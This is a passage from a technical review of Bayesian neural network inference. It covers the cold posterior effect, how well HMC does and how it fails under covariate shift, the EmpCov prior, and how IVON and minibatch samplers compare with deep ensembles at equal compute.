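The problem also appears in a network of realistic size. In *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025) used a Gaussian with one variance shared by all weights, which is even more restrictive than the mean-field family. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With the standard objective, the network reached 28.6% accuracy. Multiplying the likelihood term by the number of weights divided by the number of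 images, which amounts to a temperature below 0.001, raised accuracy to 87.3%.

This gain is too large for data augmentation to explain, although the runs used flips and crops. Bayesian averaging also contributed little. Harvey and colleagues report that predicting with the mean weights alone was about as accurate as averaging the predictions from ten samples. Cooling helped because it allowed the fit to reach good weights.

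### Seven approximations of the same posterior

If approximation error can create a cold posterior effect, the size of the effect should differ between approximations. Cheng and colleagues tested this with seven methods, four families of prior and temperatures from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. They used small convolutional networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all without augmentation.

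| Method | Benefit from cooling | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field (Bayes by Backprop and IVON) | pronounced | weakest overall |
| Linearised Laplace with a diagonal covariance | mixed | good NLL, poor ECE |
| Stein and repulsive ensembles, repulsion between weights | weak | often match or beat SGD |
| Stein and repulsive ensembles, repulsion between outputs | slight, but clearer | often match or beat SGD |

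For a given prior, data set and temperature, all seven methods are meant to approximate the same posterior. If inference were exact, their curves would be identical, so the differences must come from the approximations and from how well each one trained. This is good evidence that approximation affects the size of the cold posterior effect. We don't know which curve is closest to the exact posterior's, because nobody has run HMC on these networks for comparison.

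The nearly flat curves of the ensembles do not show that $T = 1$ is right for the exact posterior, because a handful of networks can sit near the posterior's peaks without representing its width, and changing the temperature mostly changes the width. Cheng and colleagues offer a related explanation for why ensembles are more sensitive to temperature when their members repel each other's outputs. The repulsion spreads the members' predictions out around a peak, so the peak's sharpness matters more.

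Cheng and colleagues found that the choice among Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors made little difference with any method. Fortuin and colleagues found earlier that heavy-tailed priors helped fully connected networks, but they used long minibatch chains, and their additional runs with mean-field inference also showed little sensitivity to the prior. A crude approximation may hide differences between priors that would appear with a better one. Cheng and colleagues also kept each prior's settings fixed, so they compared shapes without tuning widths.

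Several features of the experiment limit the conclusions it supports about individual methods. For each combination of method, prior, data set and temperature, the researchers tried only 8 to 18 training settings, and the final results average three runs. They chose the settings by validation accuracy, which can favour a network with poor confidence estimates, and they attribute sudden spikes in the Laplace approximation's NLL and ECE to this choice. They also describe that method's cold posterior effect inconsistently, as pronounced in the results and mixed in the conclusion. All three data sets are small by current standards, so the ranking of methods may not hold for larger ones.

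### When does a benefit from cooling count against the model?

With a mean-field method, a benefit from cooling is weak evidence of a wrong prior or likelihood, because cooling can help even when the model is correct. Wenzel and colleagues listed older variational papers as confirmation of the cold posterior effect. Those papers show that mean-field fits at $T = 1$ predict poorly, but the approximation alone may explain this. In one of the papers, Osawa and colleagues cooled for a different reason, to account for data augmentation, by cutting the penalty for distance from the prior to 1/5 or 1/10.

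The same reasoning applies to testing a new prior with mean-field inference. The best temperature might be far below 1 even with a perfect prior, so a remaining cold posterior effect would not be a reason to reject the prior.

Simulated data can separate the two explanations. When the true weights come from the prior, the exact posterior predicts best on average at $T = 1$, so any consistent benefit from cooling must come from the approximation. Odgers and colleagues found such a benefit for mean-field inference in linear models, while Wenzel and colleagues found none for their minibatch sampler in small networks. Researchers could run this check on any method, but finding no benefit from cooling in a small network doesn't guarantee the same result in a large one.

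The mean-field explanation does not apply to accurate samplers, because they do not assume that weights are independent. Samplers have other errors, but on CIFAR-10 the same sampler needed cooling only with data augmentation, so sampling error could explain the effect only if it depended on the augmentation. Approximation also cannot explain the effect that Adlam and colleagues produced in Gaussian process regression, where inference is exact.

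Results from HMC are a further reason to treat the explanations separately. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reports that cooling considerably improved HMC's predictions on noisy test images, though HMC did not need cooling on clean film reviews. Mean-field error in linear regression would suggest the opposite pattern, with cold posteriors best on familiar inputs and warmer ones best on unfamiliar inputs.

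## What happens when test data differ from training data?

Averaging over weights should help most on inputs unlike the training data. Weight settings that fit the training images equally well will mostly give the same predictions on similar images, but their predictions can differ on a blurred photograph or a kind of object not in the training data. Where they differ, the averaged prediction is less confident.

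This expectation covers two tasks that people often confuse, and a method can do well at one and badly at the other. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answers stay the same. For example, a good classifier should still recognise a cat in a noisy photograph. In out-of-distribution detection, none of the available answers is correct, as when a classifier trained on animals and vehicles receives an image of a house number. The best it can do is report low confidence, so that someone can set the image aside.

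### The 2019 benchmark

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a comparison by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), was the standard reference for both tasks. They trained image classifiers as usual and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as noise and blur, at five strengths each. The corrupted CIFAR-10 test set is called CIFAR-10-C. The table gives medians over all the corrupted test sets.

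| Method | NLL, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-10 | NLL, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1.120 | 0.127 | 2.912 | 0.102 |
| Single network, rescaled softmax | 0.871 | 0.049 | 2.837 | 0.072 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.771 | 0.034 | 3.046 | 0.043 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.823 | 0.064 | not run | not run |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 0.653 | 0.037 | 2.446 | 0.032 |

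Rescaling the softmax by a constant fitted to clean images works well on clean images and under mild corruption, but the constant cannot adapt as the corruption gets stronger. On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 test sets, the rescaled network's ECE was 0.180 or more, against 0.110 for the ensemble. On a large advertising dataset, rescaling made the Brier score slightly worse. This is good evidence that averaging can provide a benefit that rescaling can't. Extra capacity does not explain the ensemble's advantage, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better under medium or strong corruption.

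But the benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues is weak evidence about the weight posterior itself. Deep ensembles did best overall, and the benchmark included no sampler close to the exact posterior. Mean-field inference did best on MNIST, but the researchers applied it to only one layer in each block of the network on CIFAR-10 and found it difficult to get working on ImageNet.

### The near-exact posterior on corrupted photographs

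*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* repeated the CIFAR-10-C test with its long HMC chains, and HMC was the least robust method in the comparison. Deep ensembles and SGLD were consistently better. Under strong corruption, the average of 720 HMC networks was less accurate than one network trained with SGD. With the strongest pixelation, the HMC average was 44% accurate and the single network 69%, although HMC had led by six points on clean images. The two were closer on probability scores. At the highest corruption strength, HMC's average NLL was only slightly worse than the single network's, and the ECE results were mixed.

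The researchers reproduced the failure on MNIST with a small fully connected network and Gaussian noise added to the test images. At a noise level where the SGD network was almost 60% accurate, a single HMC sample was about 20% accurate, and averaging samples did not make up the difference. Cooling the posterior to $T = 0.001$ closed the gap. They only conjectured that cooling would also help on CIFAR-10-C.

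In a follow-up paper, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) tested this conjecture with a small convolutional network. Cooling the posterior to $T = 0.01$ improved accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images, but it helped only marginally across all corruptions and reduced accuracy on clean images. On MNIST, cooling helped with some kinds of noise but hurt accuracy on brightened or striped images. The poor results at $T = 1$ can't be explained by a shortage of samples, because increasing the number from 100 to 1,200 changed accuracy on corrupted MNIST images by about three points at most.

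The proof that the posterior predictive is optimal applies to each new input separately, so test inputs don't need to resemble training inputs. If the posterior does badly on noisy images, the prior, the likelihood or the inference must be wrong. The explanation in the follow-up suggests that the prior is wrong.

### A pixel that was always black

The corner pixels of MNIST digits are black, with value zero, in every training image. In a fully connected network, the first-layer weights attached to such a pixel are always multiplied by zero and cannot affect the likelihood. If the prior treats a weight $w$ of this kind as independent of the others, the posterior factorises:

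$$p(w, w_{\text{rest}} \mid D) = p(w)\; p(w_{\text{rest}} \mid D)$$

Each posterior sample therefore draws $w$ afresh from the prior. The MAP estimate instead sets $w$ to the prior's peak, which is zero.

Suppose a corruption changes 100 of these pixels from 0 to 1, and the prior standard deviation is 0.1. Each hidden unit in a sampled network then receives an extra input with standard deviation $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$, while the hidden units in the MAP network receive no extra input.

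In a linear model, these random inputs would cancel in the average, so the mean prediction would match the MAP prediction and only the uncertainty would grow. In a ReLU network, they don't cancel. For example, a unit whose normal input is −1 outputs zero in the MAP network, but the extra input raises its average output to 0.083. This difference between linear and ReLU models helps reconcile two results about temperature. Odgers and colleagues found that warm posteriors suit unfamiliar inputs in mean-field linear regression, where extra spread doesn't change the mean prediction. In a nonlinear network, the spread can also make the mean prediction worse, so cooling may help.

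Dead pixels are only the simplest case. If two neighbouring pixels are equal in every training image, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior distribution. A corruption that makes the pixels differ will then bring in a random term. In general, suppose all training inputs satisfy

$$\sum_j c_j x_j = c_0, \qquad \sum_j c_j^2 + c_0^2 = 1$$

If the first layer has an independent Gaussian prior with variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior of the combination $\sum_j c_j w_j - c_0 b$ of a unit's weights and bias $b$ is the same as its prior, $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$, while MAP sets the combination to zero. In a convolutional network, the same result holds for the small patches that the filters process. Moving a digit sideways does little harm because it leaves these patches almost unchanged, but pixel noise breaks every dependency.

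Izmailov and colleagues tested the mechanism by adding noise to MNIST images along selected directions. Noise along the 50 directions of least variation in the training images barely affected the MAP network but made the Bayesian average much worse. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. The test is convincing because it isolates the directions that the theory identifies. Natural photographs rarely satisfy such equations exactly, but they also vary very little along many directions.

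The same problem can appear without any corruption when the training set is tiny, because many combinations of pixels are then constant by chance. With 50 MNIST training images, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and MAP 66.4%. With 1,000 images, HMC reached 90.3% and MAP 90.2%. Averaging over weights therefore doesn't always help most when data are scarce.

### Why rougher approximations do better

The members of a deep ensemble are approximately MAP estimates, so their predictions too are largely unaffected by directions absent from the training data. The same is true of Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG, because they start with a trained network. This can happen even without weight decay, because networks usually start with small weights and SGD doesn't change weights that have no effect on the loss.

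Mean-field inference avoids HMC's loss of accuracy for a different reason. Its approximate posterior is too narrow along combinations of weights that the data don't constrain, such as the difference between the weights of two equal pixels. On MNIST images with Gaussian noise, a fully connected network reached 70.6% accuracy with MAP, 62.5% with mean-field inference and 43.2% with HMC. On brightened images, mean-field inference was best at 68.9%, compared with 50.6% for MAP and 22.3% for HMC. Mean-field inference isn't protected in this way against dead pixels, because its posterior over their weights can match the prior exactly.

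Good results on corrupted images are therefore poor evidence that a method approximates the posterior well. Nor does a close approximation imply good results. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* measured how closely several methods reproduced HMC's predictions on CIFAR-10-C, and found that dropout and SWAG came closer than a deep ensemble. Matching HMC more closely is not an advantage on images where HMC itself predicts badly.

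### A prior matched to the inputs

If the prior causes the damage, a better one should reduce it. Izmailov and colleagues proposed EmpCov, which gives first-layer weights the prior

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, or of their patches in a convolutional network. The constant $\alpha$ sets the scale, and $\epsilon$ is small. In a direction where the training inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so sampled networks nearly ignore that direction, as MAP does. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels.

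The EmpCov prior raised a convolutional network's accuracy on MNIST from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise, and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. On CIFAR-10, it made a small convolutional network roughly competitive with a deep ensemble, although the Bayesian average still performed worse than MAP on images with altered contrast.

EmpCov did little to improve accuracy on brightened or foggy digits, which have a different average pixel value. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of its weights. Under the standard prior in these experiments, each of a filter's 25 weights has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the sum has a standard deviation of 0.5. The brightness corruption shifts pixels by 1.44 on the network's input scale, which changes the filter's output by a random amount with standard deviation 0.72. A second prior, which favours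 filters whose weights sum to zero, greatly improved accuracy on brightened and foggy digits but not on digits with Gaussian noise.

Each prior corrects for the kind of corruption it was designed for, so choosing one requires some idea of how the test data will differ. Neither addresses misleading patterns in the training set. When ten pixels revealed the correct class during training but not at test time, the convolutional network with EmpCov had 64% accuracy, compared with 73% for a deep ensemble and 49% for MAP. The misleading pixels vary a lot in the training data, so EmpCov constrains their weights only weakly.

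### Flagging unfamiliar images

The posterior that did badly on corrupted photographs was slightly better than a deep ensemble at recognising images from another data set. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* mixed such images with CIFAR-10 test images and used the probability of the top class as each image's score. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random CIFAR-10 image scores higher than a random image from the other data set. Guessing gives 0.5.

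| Method | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC's lead over the ensemble is negligible on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10, and modest on the house numbers in SVHN. The ODIN and Mahalanobis detectors are designed for this task and need no weight posterior. On SVHN, HMC ranks about 12% of the pairs wrongly and the Mahalanobis detector about 1%. These figures give little reason to spend the compute HMC requires for detection.

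A method can also easily produce low confidence on images unlike its training data by lowering confidence on all images. In the 2019 benchmark, the rescaled single network had the most spread-out predictions on the house-number images of SVHN, ahead of the ensemble, although rescaling cannot distinguish those images from the kind the network was trained on.

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that even the exact posterior may not assign high uncertainty to unfamiliar inputs. If only two functions are possible and they differ at every input, then once the data rule one out, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even for inputs far from any training example. A posterior describes uncertainty about how labels depend on inputs, and a classifier does not model which inputs are common.

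Whether uncertainty grows away from the data therefore depends on the prior over functions. D'Angelo and Henning studied this with infinitely wide networks, which become Gaussian processes and allow exact inference in regression. Some Gaussian processes assume that function values at two inputs become less correlated as the inputs move apart:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

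In a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel and unit prior variance, the posterior variance at distance $d$ from a single noise-free observation is $1 - e^{-d^2/\ell^2}$. This is 0.22 at half the length scale $\ell$ and almost 1 at three times $\ell$, so high uncertainty marks inputs far from the data. The priors implied by common architectures, including ReLU networks, lack this property, and their uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training inputs. HMC on finite networks gave similar results, so approximation error is not the main cause.

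D'Angelo and Henning also see a trade-off between generalising well and detecting unfamiliar inputs. A prior that generalises well lets the training data determine predictions even far from that data, which removes the uncertainty that a detector needs. However, the two can improve together, since deep ensembles beat single networks at both tasks in the 2019 benchmark.

### Real shifts and newer methods

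*Beyond Deep Ensembles* went beyond the narrow test of artificial noise and used shifts that arise in practice, such as animal photographs from new camera locations and satellite images from later years. It mostly fine-tuned pretrained networks. Among the convolutional networks, ensembles were clearly more accurate and better calibrated than posterior approximations around a single solution. Using SWAG or dropout to approximate the posterior around each member's solution added only a little. Ensembling did not always improve calibration, since averaging networks that were already well calibrated tended to make the predictions underconfident.

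Tests from 2025 and 2026 do not overturn these results, but none of those described here runs a near-exact sampler on a large image classifier. *Walking on the Fiber* (2025) fits a flexible posterior around trained networks, and its log-likelihood is competitive on some CIFAR-10 corruptions and on digits rotated by up to 30 degrees. For language models, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports the best accuracy among the compared methods on five of six shifted test sets.

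Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, found a different failure of HMC when they fitted a wavy one-dimensional curve and tested outside the training range. HMC with ReLU units generally predicted more accurately than mean-field inference, but was so overconfident that its intervals almost never contained the true curve. They suggest that poor mixing may explain HMC's overconfidence in their experiments, in which case this result is evidence about the sampler and not the posterior.

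Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, let the prior depend on the new inputs as well as the training inputs, so that uncertainty rises far from the training data. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates under shift. EmpCov does the opposite, making the network ignore anything in the input that did not vary in training. That helps it classify a noisy digit, but it also removes some of the disagreement between sampled networks that could show the image is unfamiliar.

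## Do networks trained from scratch gain from weight-space inference?

Izmailov and colleagues needed about 61 million passes through the data to sample a network with roughly 250,000 weights. Researchers use rougher methods for larger networks. The mean-field optimiser IVON has trained language models with up to 773 million weights, and minibatch samplers have run on image classifiers with 11 million and 22 million weights. In their developers' experiments, both gave better predictions than ordinary training.

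Fitting a weight posterior can lead training to better weights, and it can improve predictions by averaging over many weight settings. The Bayesian argument applies only to the gain from averaging, so a fair test has to measure that gain separately.

### Better weights or a better average?

Shen and colleagues trained three language models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They trained each model once with IVON and once with AdamW, using 49.2 billion tokens per run. They then measured perplexity, the exponential of the NLL per token, on held-out text.

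| Weights | AdamW perplexity | IVON perplexity | Reduction in NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.011 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.028 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | 0.031 |

These perplexities appear to come from a single network with IVON's mean weights, because Shen and colleagues report that averaging over samples lowers the perplexity further. If so, the best-known result for large models supports IVON as an optimiser but is not evidence for Bayesian averaging.

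IVON can find better mean weights because it computes each gradient at randomly perturbed weights, which penalises solutions where the loss rises steeply nearby. Shen and colleagues suspect that this preference for flat regions explains part of the improvement. Sharpness-aware minimisation also favours flat regions but keeps only one weight setting, so this benefit may not require a posterior.

The comparison also gives IVON a slight advantage. Both optimisers took the same number of steps, but IVON took 23% longer on the smallest model and 19% longer on the middle one. Shen and colleagues took AdamW's settings from earlier work and kept its learning rate at 0.0006. For IVON, they tuned the settings on a smaller model and lowered the learning rate from 0.3 to 0.15 as the models grew. Larger models usually need lower learning rates, so AdamW's fixed rate could explain some of the growth in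 IVON's lead.

For image classifiers, Shen and colleagues report the mean weights and the average of 64 samples separately.

| Data and network | Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | SGD | 76.63 | 0.917 | 0.038 |
| | IVON, mean weights | 77.30 | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| | IVON, 64 samples | 77.46 | 0.869 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | SGD | 74.46 | 1.083 | 0.113 |
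| | IVON, mean weights | 74.51 | 1.284 | 0.152 |
| | IVON, 64 samples | 75.14 | 0.912 | 0.021 |

On ImageNet, the mean weights alone provide about four fifths of IVON's gain in accuracy over SGD and two thirds of its gain in NLL. Averaging predictions over posterior samples provides most of the improvement in calibration. On CIFAR-100, the mean weights have a worse NLL than SGD, so IVON's whole advantage in NLL comes from averaging.

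Averaging lowers the NLL by 0.372 on CIFAR-100 but by only 0.015 on ImageNet. One likely reason is that CIFAR-100 has fewer images relative to the size of the network, which leaves far more weight settings plausible. The ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 has about 220 weights per training image, while the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has about 20. The GPT-2 models had even more data per weight, since the largest processed about 64 tokens per weight, though some of the tokens were repeats. These results are consistent with the concern that averaging helps less when training sets grow along with networks, but the data sets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

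Another reason is that the CIFAR-100 network is badly overconfident at its mean weights, with an ECE of 0.152. Averaging corrects most of this. Rescaling the softmax might do so too, but Shen and colleagues list no rescaled network among their baselines. Averaging also adds 0.63 points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 0.16 points on ImageNet, small gains that rescaling could not produce.

### When samples beat the mean weights

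A network sampled from IVON's Gaussian usually predicts worse than the network with the mean weights, so averaging over samples has to make up for this loss before it improves prediction. For GPT-2, Shen and colleagues found that the average predicted better than the mean weights only with more than eight samples.

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, from October 2026, made the same comparison on a different kind of model. A prior-data fitted network takes a whole labelled table as input and predicts the labels of new rows in one pass. It learns to do this from millions of synthetic tables. The researchers trained such networks with IVON and tested them on 170 real classification data sets. The table shows the average NLL.

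| Prediction | 1.5 million weights | 2 million weights | 9 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean weights | 0.4464 | 0.4463 | 0.4338 |
| 1 sample | 0.4558 | 0.4488 | 0.4360 |
| 8 samples | 0.4493 | 0.4470 | 0.4332 |
| 64 samples | 0.4489 | 0.4459 | 0.4329 |

With 64 samples, the smallest network still predicts worse than it does with its mean weights, and the largest gains 0.0009, which is not statistically significant. On a second benchmark of 30 data sets, averaging over 64 samples improved the log predictive density by 2.5% for the smallest network and 0.2% for the largest when input tables had 1,000 rows. With 10,000 rows, averaging gave no improvement at any network size.

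The networks had trained on tables of at most 1,024 rows, so the longer tables were unfamiliar inputs, where averaging over weights should help most. Averaging separately trained networks helped there by 1.8% to 2.8%, and adding pSMILE chains to the ensemble helped by at most another 0.42%. The Gaussian around one solution seems to miss most of the disagreement that matters for prediction.

Synthetic data also raise a problem for the posterior. The researchers can generate as many tables as they like, and with enough of them the ordinary posterior shrinks to a point. They therefore replaced the number of tables with an "effective sample size", which they tuned for each network. The value they chose was ten times as large for the largest network as for the smallest, and a larger value by itself makes the posterior narrower. This may partly explain why the gain from averaging fell as network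 size increased.

### The starting value behind IVON's posterior width

On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues weighted the data by the true number of training images, which corresponds to $T = 1$. Good results at $T = 1$ are surprising because Coker and colleagues proved that the best mean-field fit can be unaffected by the data in very wide networks. Their theorem does not cover this classifier, and IVON may also avoid the problem by never reaching the best fit.

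IVON's posterior width depends on a running average of the loss's curvature, and this average changes very slowly. On CIFAR-10, each step replaces 0.001% of it. After the 200,000 steps of a training run, the starting value still has a weight of

$$0.99999^{200{,}000} \approx 0.14$$

The user chooses the starting value, which still has a weight of 0.37 at the end of the 100,000-step GPT-2 runs. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the usual choice of 0.5 gives each network weight an initial standard deviation of 0.006, compared with 0.32 under the prior.

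The starting curvature has a large effect on the results. With a value of 0.5, the ResNet-20 reached 92.7% accuracy with an ECE of 0.007, and with 5, it reached 92.3% and 0.033. With 0.01, which makes the initial posterior seven times as wide as 0.5 does, it reached only 86.7% and 0.102. The starting value should have mattered much less if the running average had settled at the network's actual curvature. IVON's posterior width therefore depends partly on tuning, even when the formula nominally uses $T = 1$.

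### Minibatch samplers on larger networks

Sommer and colleagues compared an early minibatch version of pSMILE, their microcanonical sampler, with a sampler that uses full gradients, on networks with about 700 weights. With equal numbers of passes through the data, using minibatches worsened the NLL only slightly. On three regression data sets, the minibatch version had an NLL of −0.63, −0.22 and −2.02, and the full-gradient sampler had −0.67, −0.23 and −2.20. Adaptive SGHMC had −0.18, −0.15 and −1.06.

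At larger sizes, there is no such reference, and the sampler depends heavily on its cutoff for energy errors. When Sommer and colleagues removed the cutoff from a related sampler on a ResNet-18, accuracy fell from about 91% to 10%, the same as random guessing.

They then trained a deep ensemble of each network, with eight members for the ResNet-18 and four for the others, and started one chain from each member. The Vision Transformer classified Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes, and the small GPT predicted Shakespeare one character at a time.

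| Network | Score | Deep ensemble | Ensemble with pSMILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (11.2 million weights) | Accuracy | 89.95% | 91.35% |
| | NLL | 0.303 | 0.260 |
| Vision Transformer on Imagenette (22 million) | Accuracy | 76.9% | 77.3% |
| | NLL | 0.986 | 0.771 |
| Small GPT on Shakespeare (10.8 million) | Perplexity | 4.45 | 4.30 |

Sampling improved every score, but pSMILE wasn't clearly the best sampler. On CIFAR-10, cyclical SGLD did equally well, with 91.40% accuracy and an NLL of 0.258. On Shakespeare, adaptive SGHMC did better, with a perplexity of 4.26. When the step size was ten times too large, its perplexity rose to 10.9 while pSMILE's stayed at 4.45, so pSMILE's main benefit on the language model is that it is easier to tune.

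On Imagenette, however, pSMILE was sensitive to its step size too. The gain of 0.4 points in accuracy came at the best of four step sizes, 0.15. At the two smaller ones, the gain was 0.2 points or nothing. At 0.20, accuracy fell to 70.2% and the NLL rose to 1.059, both worse than for the ensemble without sampling.

### What an ensemble could do with the same compute

Each of these chains starts from a trained network, so sampling time adds to training time. Sampling took about 10% longer than training for the ResNet-18 and 2.6 times as long as training for the small GPT. The same compute could have trained about 17 ResNet-18s instead of eight, or 14 small GPTs instead of four.

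Sommer and colleagues did not train these larger ensembles, but their results allow a rough estimate. The loss of an average over $K$ networks is approximately

$$C_\infty + \frac{a}{K}$$

which is the simplest form of the curve that Wenzel and colleagues used for posterior samples. A single ResNet-18 had an NLL of 0.439 and the ensemble of eight had 0.303. This gives $C_\infty = 0.283$ and $a = 0.156$, so 17 networks should reach about 0.292. That is still well short of the 0.260 that the sampler reached. On Shakespeare, a single network had a perplexity of 5.04, and the same calculation predicts 4.32 for 14 networks, almost the same as pSMILE's 4.30.

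The curve suggests that extra compute explains the gain on the language model but not the gain on CIFAR-10, though a curve through two points is weak evidence. A more direct comparison comes from the Shakespeare results, where one chain from one network reached a perplexity of 4.78 with 3.6 times the compute of a single training run, and four independent networks reached 4.45 with 4 times the compute.

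The gain on CIFAR-10 may still come from something other than averaging. Sommer and colleagues also report what appears to be the average loss of the individual networks, which is 0.451 for the ensemble members and 0.390 for the sampled networks. By this measure, averaging reduced the loss by 0.148 in the ensemble and by 0.130 with sampling. Disagreement among the sampled networks therefore helped no more than disagreement among the ensemble members, but the average sampled network predicted better on its own. The Vision Transformer shows the same pattern.

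The sampling phase looks partly like extra training with noise. Each ResNet-18 chain made about 150 more passes through the training images than the ensemble members, which stopped training where the chains began. The comparison lacks a control ensemble whose members train with their usual optimiser for as long as the chains run.

### Sampling close to the trained weights

Paulin and colleagues trained convolutional networks on three image tasks: classifying pictures of clothing, telling blonde from brown hair in celebrity photographs, and detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained each network for 20 epochs, averaged the weights over the last five, and then sampled around that average for 40 epochs. They formed ensembles of several sizes from 64 independent runs. The sampled ensembles were slightly more accurate and considerably better calibrated than ordinary ensembles with the same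 number of members.

Ensembles with the same number of members again use different amounts of compute, because a sampled member takes 60 epochs and an ordinary one takes at most 20. A fair comparison would match a sampled ensemble of four with an ordinary ensemble of twelve. The researchers trained 64 networks, enough to make this comparison, but they describe their results for ensembles of the same size.

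Paulin and colleagues also changed the distribution they sampled from. They added a penalty on the distance from the trained weights $w_0$:

$$U_{\text{local}}(w) = U(w) + \frac{\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2}{2\rho^2}, \qquad \rho \approx 0.14$$

They also confined each weight to an interval around its trained value. These changes keep the chain in a region where the loss is well behaved. Four chains that started near the same solution reached the same average training loss. The penalty is equivalent to multiplying the prior by a Gaussian centred on weights already fitted to the labels. The proof that the posterior predictive is optimal does not cover such a prior.

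On the clothing pictures, this approach did better than SGHMC and its cyclical version, which were meant to sample the whole posterior and ran from the same starting points for the same number of epochs. The samplers differed in how accurately they sampled as well as in what they targeted, so this doesn't show that the full posterior predicts poorly. It does suggest that, with a realistic compute budget, staying close to a trained network gives better predictions than exploring widely.

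### How good are the baselines?

The accuracies in these studies are sometimes far below those usual in practice. Shen and colleagues' single ResNet-18, trained with SGD, reached 94.0% on CIFAR-10. Sommer and colleagues' single ResNet-18 reached 85.4%, and their eight networks with pSMILE chains reached 91.4%. The two versions of the architecture differ in some details, but both have about 11 million weights. Training without data augmentation would be enough to explain a gap this large. Gains over a weak baseline may not carry over to a strong one, because a well-trained network makes fewer errors for averaging to correct.

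Reported results for IVON differ widely depending on who ran it. Shen and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.3% and an NLL of 0.175 on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Sommer and colleagues used IVON as a baseline with the default and recommended settings, and got 87.4% and 1.616. That NLL is more than three times that of their ordinary network. Cheng and colleagues, who ran IVON among several methods, also found it weak on small image sets. Part of the difference must come from the training recipe, but a method whose results vary this much needs careful tuning, and researchers comparing it with their own method have little reason to tune it carefully.

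The same applies to deterministic baselines. Shen and colleagues left one AdamW setting at the software's default, and they acknowledge that a different value might have brought AdamW's ImageNet results closer to those of SGD. IVON leads AdamW by 2.3 points there, but leads SGD by only 0.8.

Rescaling the softmax might close much of the gap in NLL between the Vision Transformer's deep ensemble (0.986) and pSMILE (0.771), but Sommer and colleagues include no rescaled ensemble in the comparison. The deep ensemble classified 76.9% of the images correctly. A forecaster that picked the same classes, always gave them a probability of 0.769, and divided the rest evenly among the other nine would have an NLL of 1.05. The ensemble's varying confidence therefore lowered its NLL by only about 0.06, as one would expect from severe overconfidence.

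A better test of IVON compares five IVON runs with a deep ensemble of five SGD networks, so that both use the same number of training runs. Shen and colleagues made this comparison with ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10. The five IVON runs, with samples from each, reached 94.4% accuracy and an NLL of 0.179, against 93.6% and 0.198 for the SGD ensemble, but their ECE was worse (0.029 against 0.014). One IVON run reached 92.7% and 0.219. It is still unclear whether sampling produced the gain. A single network with IVON's mean weights was already 0.7 points more accurate than an SGD network, so an ensemble of five mean-weight networks, with no sampling, might have done nearly as well.

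### One long run against an ensemble

The deep ensemble itself takes a lot of compute, and a larger or better-trained single network may be a stronger baseline. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* tested this by training eight full-size tabular networks, each with 27.5 million weights, for about a quarter of the steps in the official recipe. On a standard benchmark, the single networks had Elo ratings (scores based on pairwise comparisons between methods) of 1460 to 1514. Their ensemble reached 1552, and the official network, trained once for the full number of steps, reached 1575.

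The difference between 1552 and 1575 is within the margin of error. But the ensemble took 1,386 GPU hours, while the researchers estimate that the official recipe would take 467 on their hardware. One network trained for longer therefore matched eight shorter runs with about a third of the compute, and it needs only one pass per prediction. However, the ensemble's members can train in parallel, which cuts the waiting time to about 37% of the single network's.

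A larger network can also replace an ensemble. With tables of 1,000 rows, an ensemble of small networks predicted about as well as a single network of the next larger size. At the bottom of the range, eight networks with 1.5 million weights each did about as well as one with 2 million. This result may not hold for unfamiliar inputs, since Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters did not help much on strongly corrupted photographs. Averaging still helps at full size, where the ensemble of eight beat its best member, but someone with a fixed budget should consider a larger network or a longer run before training several networks.

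### How far can a single run mislead?

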